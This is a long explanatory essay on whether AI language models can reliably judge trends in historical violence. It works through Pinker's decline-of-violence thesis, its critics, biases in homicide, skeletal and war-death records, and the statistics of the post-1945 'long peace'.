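# Can AI systems reliably judge historical moral trends from quantitative records?

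## What is being asked of an AI that judges humanity's record?

A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in words. If a user asks one whether humanity has become less violent, the reply will probably read as a single finding. But it will contain separate parts, any of which can be wrong while the others are right: figures about past events, a claim that those figures have moved in some direction and, quite often, a judgement about whether people have improved.

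European homicide illustrates the difference between a record, a trend claim and a moral verdict. Coroners and town officials wrote down killings for centuries, and scholars have turned the surviving papers into estimates. The record consists of these surviving or reconstructed figures. In *The Golden Age of Humanity?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker and his co-author Marian Tupy (2025) use such figures to make a trend claim, an empirical statement that some quantity has risen or fallen over time. They say the average rate in European countries fell from around 40 killings per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to closer to 1 today. They then reach a moral verdict, using this fall and the end of judicial torture and public burnings to argue that modern life is more moral than medieval Christendom.

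A reader can object at any of these steps. The historian Sara Butler, in a 2018 issue of the journal Historical Reflections devoted to Pinker's work, disputes the record. She argues that nobody can say definitively how violent the medieval world was, or whether it was more violent than the present. Someone else might accept the fall from 40 to 1 and still doubt that people became better, since they may kill less because the police are more likely to catch them. If a user asks about violence and an AI answers about virtue, the figures alone don't support its conclusion.

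### What Pinker claimed in 2011

The modern dispute took its shape from *The Better Angels of our Nature* (2011), in which Pinker argued that violence has declined over long stretches of time and that people today may be living in the most peaceable era of the species' existence. He immediately added that the decline has not been smooth, has not brought violence to zero, and is "not guaranteed to continue". He described his subject as a collection of statistical trends that call for an explanation, and wrote that he did not start from a moral saga of justice against evil.

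The claim covers much more than war. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker defines violence roughly as a dictionary would, as physical force intended to cause damage or injury, and says that he concentrates on violence against sentient beings. His list includes homicide, assault, rape, robbery and kidnapping, as well as institutional violence such as war, genocide, corporal and capital punishment, and deliberate famine. He leaves out verbal aggression, economic inequality and pollution because, he says, nobody can write a coherent book about bad things in general. He groups the declines into six trends.

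| Trend | Period | What fell, in Pinker's account | Main kinds of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacification Process | from about 5,000 years ago | violent death rates, roughly fivefold, as people came under the first governments | excavated remains, studies of non-state societies |
| Civilizing Process | late Middle Ages to the 20th century | European homicide rates, between tenfold and fiftyfold | coroners' and town records |
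| Humanitarian Revolution | from the 17th and 18th centuries | slavery, duelling, judicial torture, sadistic punishment | dates of abolition, execution rates |
| Long Peace | since the Second World War | war among great powers and developed states | datasets of wars |
| New Peace | since 1989 | civil war, genocide, repression, terrorism | conflict datasets, estimates of mass killing |
| Rights Revolutions | since the late 1950s | violence against minorities, women, children, homosexuals and animals | crime statistics, opinion surveys |

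Pinker is not equally confident in all of these. He calls the New Peace "more tenuous" and chose its name to reflect that. A finding that wars between states have not become rarer would weaken the case for the Long Peace but would not change the homicide figures. A model would therefore be wrong to cite that finding as a refutation of Pinker's whole thesis, or to cite falling homicide as evidence about war.

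Most of the measurements are rates. For a single country or city, Pinker divides deaths by the population of that place at the time, and for comparisons across many centuries he generally divides by the population of the world. This normalisation can have a very large effect. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives a middle estimate of 73 million deaths for the Second World War, in a world of about 2.3 billion people, and 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, in a world of about 240 million. By count, the war was more than five times as deadly, but by share of humanity the rebellion was worse, at about 5.4 per cent against 3.2. Cirillo and Taleb, who are probability researchers, also warn that the true toll of the rebellion could be a tenth of the usual figure, which would make the war far deadlier on both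 measures. The ranking therefore depends on an uncertain death toll and on the choice of denominator, and a short answer to the user would normally mention neither.

Pinker defends measuring violence relative to population. He argues that a growing population contains more potential murderers and despots, so something must have changed if the number of victims doesn't grow as fast. He also asks readers to imagine living in a given era and consider their chance of becoming a victim of violence. This second argument is partly ethical, because it concerns what people ought to care about when they compare two societies. Some of his critics reject dividing by population on statistical grounds.

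Pinker is more careful about the future than many summaries of his work suggest. He says that violence might increase, and that his argument is about a decrease that has already happened. He predicts that slavery, the burning of heretics and wars between developed states will not return any time soon, but he calls terrorist attacks, civil wars and wars involving non-democracies too capricious to forecast.

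### Who disagrees, and about what

Several scholars of war share Pinker's view that violence has fallen. In *Winning the War on War* (2011), Joshua Goldstein argued that armed conflict has declined worldwide. The political scientist Azar Gat argues in *Is war declining* (2013) that the first massive fall in violent death came when the state emerged. A later essay on Gat's work, *Is War Declining: Why and Where?*, adds that the three longest periods of peace among the great powers all came after 1815, and that two of them (1815 to 1854 and 1871 to 1914) came before nuclear weapons existed.

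A second group, who study the statistics of war, object to inferring a lasting change from a quiet period. Cirillo and Taleb examined 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years and found that the data did not establish a trend towards peace. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states and could not distinguish their sizes and timing from those produced by a process whose rules never change. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller told an audience at the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that no long-term decline of war appears "regardless of how you measure it". His account on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Social Science Space reproduced, differs slightly. There he said he tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in one of them, at the end of the Cold War.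 The two statements are compatible if that decline does not count as long-term, but a model with access to only one of them would overstate or understate how firm Braumoeller's position was.

Part of the trouble is that the disputants use "long peace" differently. Here it means the period since 1945 without a direct war between the greatest powers on the scale of the world wars. Pinker uses it for the fact that great powers, and developed states in general, stopped fighting one another. Clauset tests a wider claim, that wars between any states, especially large wars, have become markedly less frequent and severe. Cirillo and Taleb use the phrase for the claim that violence as such has been declining. Evidence against a decline in all violence need not count against the claim that the greatest powers have avoided another war on that scale.

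The historians mostly raise a different complaint, about the figures themselves and what they leave out. In the same issue of Historical Reflections, Richard Bessel questions whether modern data on homicide and battlefield deaths are reliable and comparable over time, while Mark Micale objects that Pinker's idea of violence omits colonial and environmental harm, among other kinds. Butler says that the medieval evidence cannot settle the matter, but Randolph Roth goes further and says that the data historians have gathered do not show long-term declines. Bessel allows that Pinker may have a stronger case about growing public sensitivity to violence, though he finds it hard to connect that sensitivity with the number of violent acts.

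Gordon Burt of the Conflict Research Society, reviewing a later book in which seventeen historians attack Pinker's account, asks whether the dispute is a two-sided conflict or a distribution of opinion. The second description fits better. Gat and Goldstein defend declines in armed violence but need not defend everything in Pinker's table, and Clauset's result about wars between states does not apply to medieval England. A model that sorted these writers into two sides of equal weight would misdescribe the debate, even if the result looked fair.

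### How a model can arrive at an answer

Developers build a language model by running a program over an enormous amount of text. The program adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting what comes next in a passage, and further training shapes it to answer questions helpfully. When a model answers from memory, it composes the reply from what those numbers have preserved of the text, without looking anything up in a table of wars. The reply may be correct, and often is for famous events, but it comes without a document that the user can check. If the model names a source, it may have reconstructed the name or the figure too. Its memory also ends at the date of the training text, so the latest wars may be missing.

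Many models can instead search for sources and read them before replying. The user can then check those sources, but the answer depends partly on which pages the model chooses. For example, in a University of Colorado Boulder press article about his research, *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), Clauset says that attempts to make peace, judged by the statistics, "have not changed the frequency of war". In a scholarly chapter published a year later, he writes that his modelling can rule out a dramatic change in the rules that generate wars, but not a smaller one. A model that read only the press article would quote him accurately but overstate what his analysis established.

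In the third arrangement, a model receives a dataset and writes and runs code to analyze it. It can then test whether a conclusion holds under a different assumption, which it could not do from recall alone. It also has to make the decisions that a human analyst makes. Clauset used the years 1823 to 2003, did not divide deaths by population, and counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. He reports that other high thresholds gave similar results. An AI analyst given the same file and told to "find out whether war has declined" would have to make each of these choices, and the user might never learn that it had made them.

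These three routes lead to different kinds of error, so evidence about one transfers poorly to the others. A model that recalls medieval dates poorly might still analyse a clean table well.

### What would make the answer reliable

Because the user's question has no agreed answer, we can judge an AI's reliability by its accuracy, calibration, stability and disclosure, rather than by whether it reaches the right conclusion.

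Accuracy concerns the facts in the answer, including who holds which view. A figure is accurate only relative to a rule for counting. Clauset reports that the Correlates of War, the standard dataset of interstate wars, lists 16,634,907 battle deaths for the Second World War. Battle deaths are those that a dataset's rules count as caused directly by fighting, usually excluding deaths from famine or disease. Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate is 73 million, more than four times as high, and their dataset includes civilians as well as soldiers. Either number can be a correct answer to "how many people died?" if the model explains what the number covers. A model that used the smaller figure for the Second World War and an all-causes estimate for an earlier war would create an artificial decline, even though both sources are respectable.

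Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 90 per cent confidence to each of a hundred historical claims, about ninety should be true. Researchers can measure this where answers are known, as with dates or the contents of a dataset, but they cannot do so directly for the claim that the long peace reflects a lasting change. Clauset estimates, according to the University of Colorado Boulder, that the post-war pattern would have to hold for at least another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. In the meantime, researchers can check whether a model that is overconfident on verifiable claims expresses the same level of confidence on unverifiable ones.

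A reliable answer should also stay the same when only irrelevant details of the question change, such as whether the user asks if violence has "declined" or "increased", which option comes first, or whether the user mentions a political party in passing. Other changes should affect the answer because they change the subject. "War" is narrower than "violence", and the number of people killed is a different quantity from the risk of being killed. A model that gave the same answer to all of these questions would not be useful, so a fair test has to distinguish rewording from a change of subject.

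Disclosure means stating the choices behind the model's conclusion: which kinds of violence it includes, whether it uses deaths or rates, where the series starts and stops, and what moral standard any verdict applies. Pinker does this well for population, since he explains and defends his denominator, so a reader who disagrees knows what to dispute. A reader given only the answer "yes, violence has fallen sharply" can't tell which choices to question, even if every figure behind it is sound.

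A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it might give the same false death toll however the question is worded, or list its assumptions carefully and then state the result with far too much confidence.

The decline-of-violence dispute is a good case for testing all four. Much of the data is public, so others can check an analysis. Competent people have studied overlapping evidence and still disagree, which makes undue certainty easier to notice. The moral stakes are plain, so a model could move from describing a trend to giving a moral verdict. One drawback is that Pinker's book is famous, and models have very likely been trained on many summaries, reviews and rebuttals of it, so a fluent account of the controversy may be closer to recitation than to judgement.

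No published experiment seems to have tested current models on this dispute. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from tests of the separate skills that an answer needs, such as recalling history, analysing a shared dataset and stating confidence honestly. Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A model that gets death tolls wrong, or changes its conclusion when the wording changes, will have the same problem with the larger question. But a model that does well on each skill alone could still combine them badly, for instance by computing a correct rate and then treating it as proof that people have become kinder.

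## How trustworthy are the records of past violence?

The death tolls that a model recalls, looks up or calculates with come from records that people usually made for other purposes and that survive only in part. Source bias is systematic error that arises because people recorded, preserved or counted some events differently from others. It distorts trends mainly when it changes over time. If clerks missed half of all killings in every century, the rates would be too low, but the proportional fall from one century to the next would still be right. For each type of record, we therefore need to know which way it errs and whether the error was larger in the past than it is now.

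### Skeletons and foragers

Pinker's long-term account of violence begins with skeletal evidence. He combined two earlier compilations, by the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley and the economist Samuel Bowles, into a list of 21 prehistoric cases, and calculated that on average about 15 per cent of people had died in war. In *Pinker's List*, the anthropologist Brian Ferguson (2013) reviewed each case and rejected seven. Gobero, in Niger, had no violent deaths. Three others had a single victim each, who might have been murdered rather than killed in war, and three more duplicated evidence already on the list under another name. Removing the seven doesn't lower the average, because most of them had low percentages. On the figures Ferguson gives, the remaining fourteen average about 17 or 18 per cent.

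His argument therefore depends on showing that the remaining fourteen are unusual. At Crow Creek in South Dakota, attackers massacred 486 people in the fourteenth century. The list's figure of 60 per cent comes from dividing the dead by an estimate of the village's population, so it describes one attack on one farming village, not a normal rate of death. In the southern Great Plains before AD 500, only one of 173 skeletons shows signs of a violent death. A list of sites that became known for their violence will miss sites with so little violence.

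Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Nubia that is probably 12,000 to 14,000 years old, is harder to interpret. Its excavator found stone pieces in or beside 24 of 59 bodies and interpreted them as parts of weapons. Ferguson is doubtful, because many were unworked chips and some lay inside skulls that had no entry wound. He cites a bone specialist who accepted only four violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons. *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, a 2021 re-examination, raised the count again, reporting clear projectile marks on 25 of the 41 people who had injuries. Some skeletons had both healed and unhealed injuries, so these people had been attacked more than once, and the cemetery can't simply be the aftermath of one battle.

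The choice of sites can exaggerate violence, but skeletons usually understate it, since an arrow through the belly may leave no mark on the bones. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* reports that only 68 per cent of modern victims of fatal assault have a skeletal injury. If ancient killings left marks equally often, the true number of victims would be about one and a half times the visible number, before any allowance for bones that have rotted. Injury rates can also be mistaken for death rates. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* covers 2,363 people from six regions. On average, about 11 per cent had a head injury, but only about 3 per cent had a lethal one, so using the first figure as a death rate would more than triple the estimate of killings.

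Anthropologists can also study hunter-gatherers who lived recently enough for someone to describe them. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013), Fry and Söderberg examined killings in these societies. Of the 135 killings with a clearly identified killer and victim, 55 per cent involved one killer and one victim, which looks more like murder than war. The anthropologist Luke Glowacki disagrees with Fry about how far mobile foragers took part in war, and replied to a newer article by Fry in *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers participated in war* (2025). In *The controversial origins of war and peace* (2024), Glowacki had acknowledged some support for both an ancient and a recent origin of war.

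Some of this dispute is about war and some is about killing in general, and the two are easy to confuse. A society without war can still have a high murder rate. Our World in Data's *Data review* notes that neither skeletons nor ethnographies (written descriptions of living societies) can reliably show whether a killer came from the victim's own group. Fry's finding would therefore weaken claims about prehistoric war much more than claims about prehistoric violence.

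*Violence Before Agriculture*, a report by Thomson and Halstead for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, is the most careful attempt to combine anthropological and archaeological evidence. They considered only people who did not farm. They concluded that Pinker's 15 per cent is much too high for the period before agriculture, partly because early farmers seem to have killed one another more often than foragers did. But they still found more lethal violence among foragers than in the twentieth century, even counting its wars and genocides. The rate was about 1.7 times as high in the median society that anthropologists had observed, and about 1.4 times as high in the archaeological data. Compared with the years 2000 to 2019, it was at least 13 times as high.

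Pinker, who reviewed the report, called it "admirably thorough and fair" but disagreed with some of its conclusions. The report expresses less confidence in the numbers than a reader of the charts might have. Of its 13,732 pre-agricultural skeletons, only 154 are more than 14,000 years old, and its relatively high estimate for the Palaeolithic, or Old Stone Age, comes almost entirely from Jebel Sahaba. The estimates also rely on a guess about how many killings leave no trace. The foragers whom anthropologists met mostly lived in deserts, rainforests and other places that farmers did not want, often in close contact with farming peoples. Contact with a state can also reduce killing. Cold Takes' *Has life gotten better supplement* points to a fairly dramatic fall in violent deaths among the !Kung of southern Africa after a state established its authority over them. The comparison with prehistory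 therefore gives some support to a decline, but the size of that decline is largely guesswork.

### Chronicles and tax registers

Historians have used state population counts, usually made for taxation, to estimate how many people died in wars whose dead nobody counted at the time. The best-known example is the An Lushan rebellion in China (755–763). Cirillo and Taleb list a low estimate of 8 million dead, a middle estimate of 13 million and a high estimate of 36 million. Dividing these estimates, and theirs for the Second World War, by the world population they use for each period gives the following shares.

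| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Lushan rebellion | 8 million (3.3%) | 13 million (5.4%) | 36 million (15.0%) |
| Second World War | 48 million (2.1%) | 73 million (3.2%) | 85 million (3.7%) |

The high estimate of the rebellion's death toll is 4.5 times the low one, whereas the ratio for the Second World War is less than two. By the high estimate, the rebellion killed about one in seven people on earth, a far larger share than anything in the twentieth century. By the low estimate, the share is within the range for the Second World War. If the true toll was only a tenth of the usual figure, the share was about half a per cent.

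Scholars long estimated such losses of life by comparing the number of people on China's tax registers before and after the rebellion. But a register lists only the people officials manage to reach. Cirillo and Taleb point out that the rebellion may have reduced the number of surveyors and tax collectors, so the later count could have dropped even if nobody had died.

Suppose a war kills 100,000 of a province's one million registered inhabitants, and afterwards the government controls only enough of the province to register 60 per cent of the survivors. The new register would contain 540,000 names. Subtracting one total from the other would give 460,000 deaths, more than four times the true number. People who fled to another province or hid from the tax collector would also be counted as dead. The error is worst where a war did most damage to the government, so it inflates exactly the disasters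 that stand out in a long historical series.

Death tolls from other sources don't all count the same kinds of death. According to Cirillo and Taleb, figures for the Roman siege of Jerusalem include people who starved, while those for some other wars cover only soldiers killed by the enemy. Tolls for modern wars can also be unreliable. For Algeria's war of independence, some estimates come from the French army and others from the rebels, and none of them is scientific.

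Historians also inflate past wars when they group many campaigns under one name. The "Mongol invasions" cover fighting across the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and the Hundred Years' War lasted, with long interruptions, from 1337 to 1453. The largest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data, measured by the share of humanity killed, is China's Three Kingdoms period. They enter it as one event with about 38 million dead between 220 and 280, close to 19 per cent of the people then alive. Each world war also included many battles in distant places, but those battles took place within a few years.

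One remedy is to cut long conflicts into pieces of at most 25 years. The Three Kingdoms would then become three events, and the Hundred Years' War five. Cirillo and Taleb mention this method but ask why the limit should be 25 years and not 17, which would produce four and seven events instead. Grouping conflicts under one name changes the number of wars and the size of the largest, but not how many people died in a century. It therefore distorts a claim that wars have become smaller, but not a claim about total deaths. Historians have grouped conflicts this way more often for antiquity and the Middle Ages, so the distortion favours Pinker's side of the argument.

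Unrecorded wars, by contrast, make the past look more peaceful than it was. Cirillo and Taleb have no data on conflicts among the peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived, and they expect gaps for ancient Europe and sixteenth-century China too. They think it implausible that historians of Europe, Asia and Africa overlooked a war with a million dead, so most of the missing wars are probably smaller. Even so, the gaps make death rates in particular too low, because an analyst who divides recorded deaths by world population counts the people of the pre-Columbian Americas but not their war deaths.

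### Killings in European towns

The homicide figures are the strongest evidence that violence has declined, because they come from many separate local studies and show such a large fall. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, the criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) explains how historians calculate a medieval rate. In 1278 royal judges visiting London inquired into every killing since the court's last visit, 25 years earlier, and their clerks recorded 145. That is about six a year, or about 15 per 100,000 people if London had around 40,000 inhabitants and about 7 if it had twice as many. The count of killings is fairly good, but historians have to estimate the population because nobody took a census.

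Eisner collected about 390 such estimates from more than ninety publications, and they show the tenfold to fiftyfold fall that Pinker reports. In Amsterdam the rate fell from about 50 per 100,000 in the fifteenth century to about 1 in the nineteenth. In Kent, an unbroken series of homicide indictments from 1560 to 1985 shows a fall from between 3 and 6 to between 0.3 and 0.7. Eisner also reports a rise in most European countries after about 1950.

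Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues re-examined the sources behind Eisner's database in *Hard numbers* (2021) and concluded that those sources do not support the claim of a long decline. The argument relies most on England, which has almost no usable records between about 1350 and 1559, leaving a gap between the medieval figures and the Kent series. The records also differ in kind. Some list bodies that an official examined, others list people who stood trial, and German towns kept lists of offenders who had been banished or had fled. For Amsterdam from the 1660s onwards, the surviving inspection reports describe the injury but not how it happened, so the historian Pieter Spierenburg had to decide which deaths were homicides. Eisner also used figures for fifteenth-century Constance even though the historian who had gathered them objected to turning medieval records into rates.

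These faults are serious, but only some of them exaggerate the decline. A coroner who took a bribe to record a killing as an accident made his century look safer, and trial records leave out killers whom nobody caught. Both faults would hide early killings and make the measured fall smaller than the real one. Underestimating a town's population exaggerates the decline, as the London example shows, and so does listing an accident as a homicide.

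Error alone could explain Kent's tenfold fall only if historians had overcounted early killings, or undercounted the people of Kent, by roughly a factor of ten. Schwerhoff and colleagues give good reasons to distrust any particular medieval number, but their objections do much less to weaken a series that covers one county and begins after the gap. Eisner also argues that the many local studies agree too closely for systematic distortion to be a plausible explanation. The evidence for a large fall in English homicide since 1560 therefore looks strong. The familiar fourteenth-century rate of 40 per 100,000 is less certain, and so is any estimate of the total fall that starts from it.

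Agreement among popular charts adds little evidence. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* (2026) still takes its early figures, and all its figures for England and Wales, from Eisner's work. If a model finds the same curve on several websites, they may all be using the same database.

Medicine also complicates the comparison, because a stabbing that would have killed someone in 1300 may now end in a hospital stay. Eisner says in Brewminate's *Murder map reveals medieval London's meanest streets* that more than 18 per cent of medieval London's homicide victims lived for at least a week after the attack. One saddle-maker died three weeks after a rival cut off his fingers. Modern doctors would probably have saved most of the victims who survived that long, so a drop in homicides may reflect antibiotics and surgery as well as changes in behaviour.

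Medicine can't account for the whole fall in homicide, though. Even if modern treatment would have saved three out of every four victims in thirteenth-century London, which is a generous assumption, the rate of 15 would drop to just under 4, still several times the recent rate in Kent. When the original gap is small, the same correction can change the conclusion. Thomson and Halstead found lethal violence among foragers to be only 1.4 to 1.7 times the twentieth-century level, and once they allow for better medical care, they no longer think it obvious that foragers were more violent. Medicine affects counts of battle deaths too, because if army surgeons save more of the wounded, deaths per battle fall even when soldiers shoot one another just as often.

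### What datasets of modern wars leave out

For wars of the last two centuries, researchers can use datasets with written rules about what to include. The Correlates of War project lists a conflict between states as a war only if at least 1,000 combatants died in battle. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program includes a conflict in any calendar year in which fighting kills at least 25 people, and calls it a war if deaths reach 1,000. It has separate categories for fighting between groups that involves no government and for one-sided attacks on civilians.

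A user who asks about "war" may not realise how much the answer depends on which kinds of killing are counted. In 1994 the Rwandan genocide killed hundreds of thousands of people, most of them unarmed. Jawad, Hone and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*, left 500,907 of those deaths out of their graphs of battle deaths over time, and said so in a note. Someone who copied the curve without the note would greatly understate the killing in 1994.

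Battle counts also omit people who die because a war has closed the clinics, fouled the water or ruined the harvest. Jawad and colleagues estimated the number of these deaths using data from 193 countries from 1990 to 2017. They removed battle deaths from the mortality figures and compared a country's remaining death rate in the year after it had been at war with its rate at other times, adjusting for income, schooling, drought and several other influences. War was associated with 81.5 extra civilian deaths a year per 100,000 people, or 29.4 million over the period. Infectious disease, malnutrition and the dangers of childbirth and early infancy accounted for 21 million of them, chronic conditions such as heart disease for 6 million, and injuries for 2.4 million. Conflicts with fewer than 1,000 deaths showed no clear effect.

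The estimate is less certain than the researchers' range of 22.1 to 36.6 million deaths suggests, because their range for the underlying rate is proportionally much wider, from 14.3 to 148.8 extra deaths per 100,000 people. Wars also tend to break out in countries with other problems, and a statistical model can adjust only for problems that someone has measured. But if even the lowest of these figures is roughly right, a count of battle deaths misses millions of people whom war killed.

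Comparing a modern count of battle deaths with an older toll from all causes creates a false appearance of decline. The error is larger if the older toll was estimated from a drop in the number of people on a tax register, because that method also counts people who merely moved as dead. Small conflicts can make violence appear to increase, since a skirmish that kills 30 people today is entered in a database and one from the year 900 is almost certainly missing.

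Governments also influence the record by choosing what to call a war. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a survey in the Annual Review of Political Science, concludes that international law and norms have changed how people discuss and present war more than whether they fight it. This is a reason to trust death counts more than counts of declared wars, even though death counts have faults.

### When a blank becomes a zero

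Anyone who compiles historical data has to decide what to enter where no evidence survives. A dispute about religion shows how much this decision can matter. In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues published a paper in Nature about moralizing gods, which are gods or spirits that punish people for wronging one another. Some scholars think that belief in such gods helped large societies to form. Whitehouse's team tested this idea with records of 414 societies in 30 regions from Seshat, a databank that codes facts about past societies century by century. They concluded that moralizing gods appear only after a society has grown to around a million people, which would mean that the belief did not cause the growth.

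Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the computer code behind the original paper. Of the 801 observations of moralizing gods in the analysis, 490 (61 per cent) were labelled "unknown" in the databank. The code changed them all to "absent", and the original paper's description of its methods did not mention the change. The unknowns came mostly from smaller societies without writing. In Hawaii, for instance, the first recorded presence of moralizing gods dates from when Europeans arrived and wrote down the islanders' beliefs. Only one of the twelve regions in the main test had a known absence of moralizing gods before the first known presence.

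The critics then checked how much the result depended on those cells. When they moved each first appearance back by one century, the smallest step the data allow, the main finding reversed, and moralizing gods now came before the steepest growth in social complexity. When they dropped the unknown cases and estimated the dates from the remaining data, moralizing gods emerged on average about 960 years before their first appearance in the databank.

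Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in July 2021. In the retraction notice (reprinted by Retraction Watch, 2021), they accepted that they should not have converted the missing values to zeros during the analysis, but said refined data still strongly supported their original conclusions. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, also by the team, had argued that the critics mishandled places where conquest or contact had brought the gods in from an already complex society. Beheim and colleagues had rerun the test on six regions where this did not happen, and say the results were compatible with their own. A corrected version of the study, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, came out in another journal in 2022 and again reports that the main findings hold. So the retraction does not prove that the gods came first. Beheim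 told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about how much data was missing.

Records of war also have gaps. If an analyst enters zero for every century with no recorded war in Australia or the Americas, the past will look more peaceful, and a real decline in violence could look smaller or even like a rise. An AI analyst that receives only the finished table cannot tell which zeros mean peace and which mean missing records.

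## What can decades without a very large war prove?

Even a perfect list of wars would not settle whether the world has become safer since 1945 or has just been lucky. The answer depends on how often very large wars happen if the risk of war stays the same, and there have been few such wars to count. Clauset's list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 is a good starting point because its death tolls are more consistent than those for older wars.

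### Why war has no typical size

In the 1940s the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed two rules about wars. The first is that their sizes follow a power law, meaning that the frequency of wars falls as a fixed power of their size. The second is that a new war is equally likely to begin in any year, however long the world has been at peace. Together the rules describe a stationary process, one whose probabilities do not change over time. Clauset tested both rules against the 95 wars and found that the wars' sizes and the gaps between them were consistent with the rules.

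The power law holds only for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Among these, the probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to 1 divided by x to the power 1.53. For wars that kill at least x people, the exponent is smaller by 1, or 0.53. Ten to the power 0.53 is about 3.4, so wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30 per cent as frequent. Of the 51 wars, we would therefore expect about 15 to exceed 70,610 deaths, four or five to exceed 706,100, and one or two to exceed 7 million.

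Clauset uses human height to show how strange a power law is. If Americans' heights followed one, with today's average of about 1.7 metres, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass one tiny person after another and could easily conclude that Americans were short before reaching a giant. Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed, because rare, enormous values account for much of the total.

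With an exponent of 1.53, even the average size of a war is unstable. Each tenfold range of war sizes contains about 30 per cent as many wars as the range below it, but each war kills about ten times as many people, so the range adds about three times as many deaths. If war sizes had no upper limit, the theoretical mean would be infinite. The average of a real list is finite, but it depends mostly on whether the list includes a very large war. Suppose that fifty wars killed an average of 60,000 people each. Adding one war with 16.6 million battle deaths, the Correlates of War figure for the Second World War, would raise the average to about 385,000.

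A trend measured from the end of a giant war is unreliable, because almost any period that follows will look peaceful by comparison. Taleb, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, calls the apparent drop in violence after 1945 a "natural optical illusion". *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, by Cirillo and Taleb, gives an earlier example. In 1858 the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that war was steadily declining, citing nearly forty years of peace that had only recently ended. Cirillo and Taleb allow that he was more or less right for another five decades, until the two world wars. His mistake shows that a long lull can be followed by very large wars, but one failed prediction doesn't show how often such predictions fail.

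### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of those began after 1913. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, about half the earlier rate. Clauset asked how often a period with so few large wars would occur by chance.

To simulate each history, Clauset kept the year in which each of the 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. The same size could come up several times or never, so one history might contain three wars as deadly as the Second World War and another none. Since the draw ignored the date, the simulated histories had no underlying trend in how deadly wars were. About 62 per cent of them still contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11 per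 cent contained an outburst like that of 1914 to 1939, with ten or more large wars in 27 years or less.

This simulation keeps the real starting dates, so it can't detect a change in how often wars begin. Clauset tested the gaps between wars separately and reports that two other versions of the simulation led to similar conclusions.

The figure of 62 per cent is how often a quiet period like the post-war one would appear somewhere in the record if nothing ever changed. It is not the probability that nothing changed after 1945, because Clauset assumed an unchanging world and did not calculate how likely it was. An AI that told a user "there is a 62 per cent chance that the long peace is luck" would be confusing these two probabilities.

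### A quiet period somewhere, or this one?

The word "somewhere" matters a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a researcher had chosen the years 1940 to 2003 before seeing any data, and large wars arrive at random at the overall average rate of 24 in 181 years. The expected number in those 64 years is 24 × 64/181, or about 8.5. The actual number would follow a Poisson distribution with that mean, the standard formula for counts of independent random events. The chance of five or fewer is about 15 per cent.

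The result is much lower than 62 per cent mainly because it is the chance that a single stretch of 64 years, chosen in advance, will be quiet. A record of 181 years contains 118 such stretches. They overlap, so they are far from independent, but it is still much more likely that at least one of them will be quiet. A smaller difference is that Clauset kept the wars' real starting dates, whereas the illustration scatters wars evenly over time.

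Which figure is more relevant depends on why someone picked out the post-war years. Someone who noticed them because they were quiet should allow for the other quiet periods they might have noticed instead. But there were reasons to expect a change around 1945, such as nuclear weapons and the founding of the United Nations, and these favour the fixed window. The historian John Gaddis popularised the phrase "long peace" in 1986, four decades into the period, so the choice of window was not wholly independent of the outcome. Starting in 1945 also makes the period look more peaceful, because a window that opened in 1939 would include the Second World War.

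Neither figure comes close to the usual standard for statistical significance, which requires that chance alone would produce so extreme a result less than 5 per cent of the time. To estimate when the long peace would meet that standard, Clauset extended his simulated histories beyond 2003, with new wars starting at the historical rate. He compared them with a future in which one large war still began every 12.8 years. It would take another 100 to 140 years for 95 per cent of the simulated histories to accumulate more large wars than this future would (*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset, 2018). Even if no large war broke out anywhere after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

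Taken at face value, his model also gives a 43 per cent chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. That forecast assumes that the rules have not changed, so it is not evidence that they haven't.

### The average that the record hides

Cirillo and Taleb looked for a trend over a far longer period. Their 565 conflicts, each with more than 3,000 dead, run from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. They analysed the tolls both as recorded and after scaling them up to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. Scaling raises the middle estimate for the Second World War from 73 million to about 228 million, and the estimate for the An Lushan rebellion from 13 million to about 389 million.

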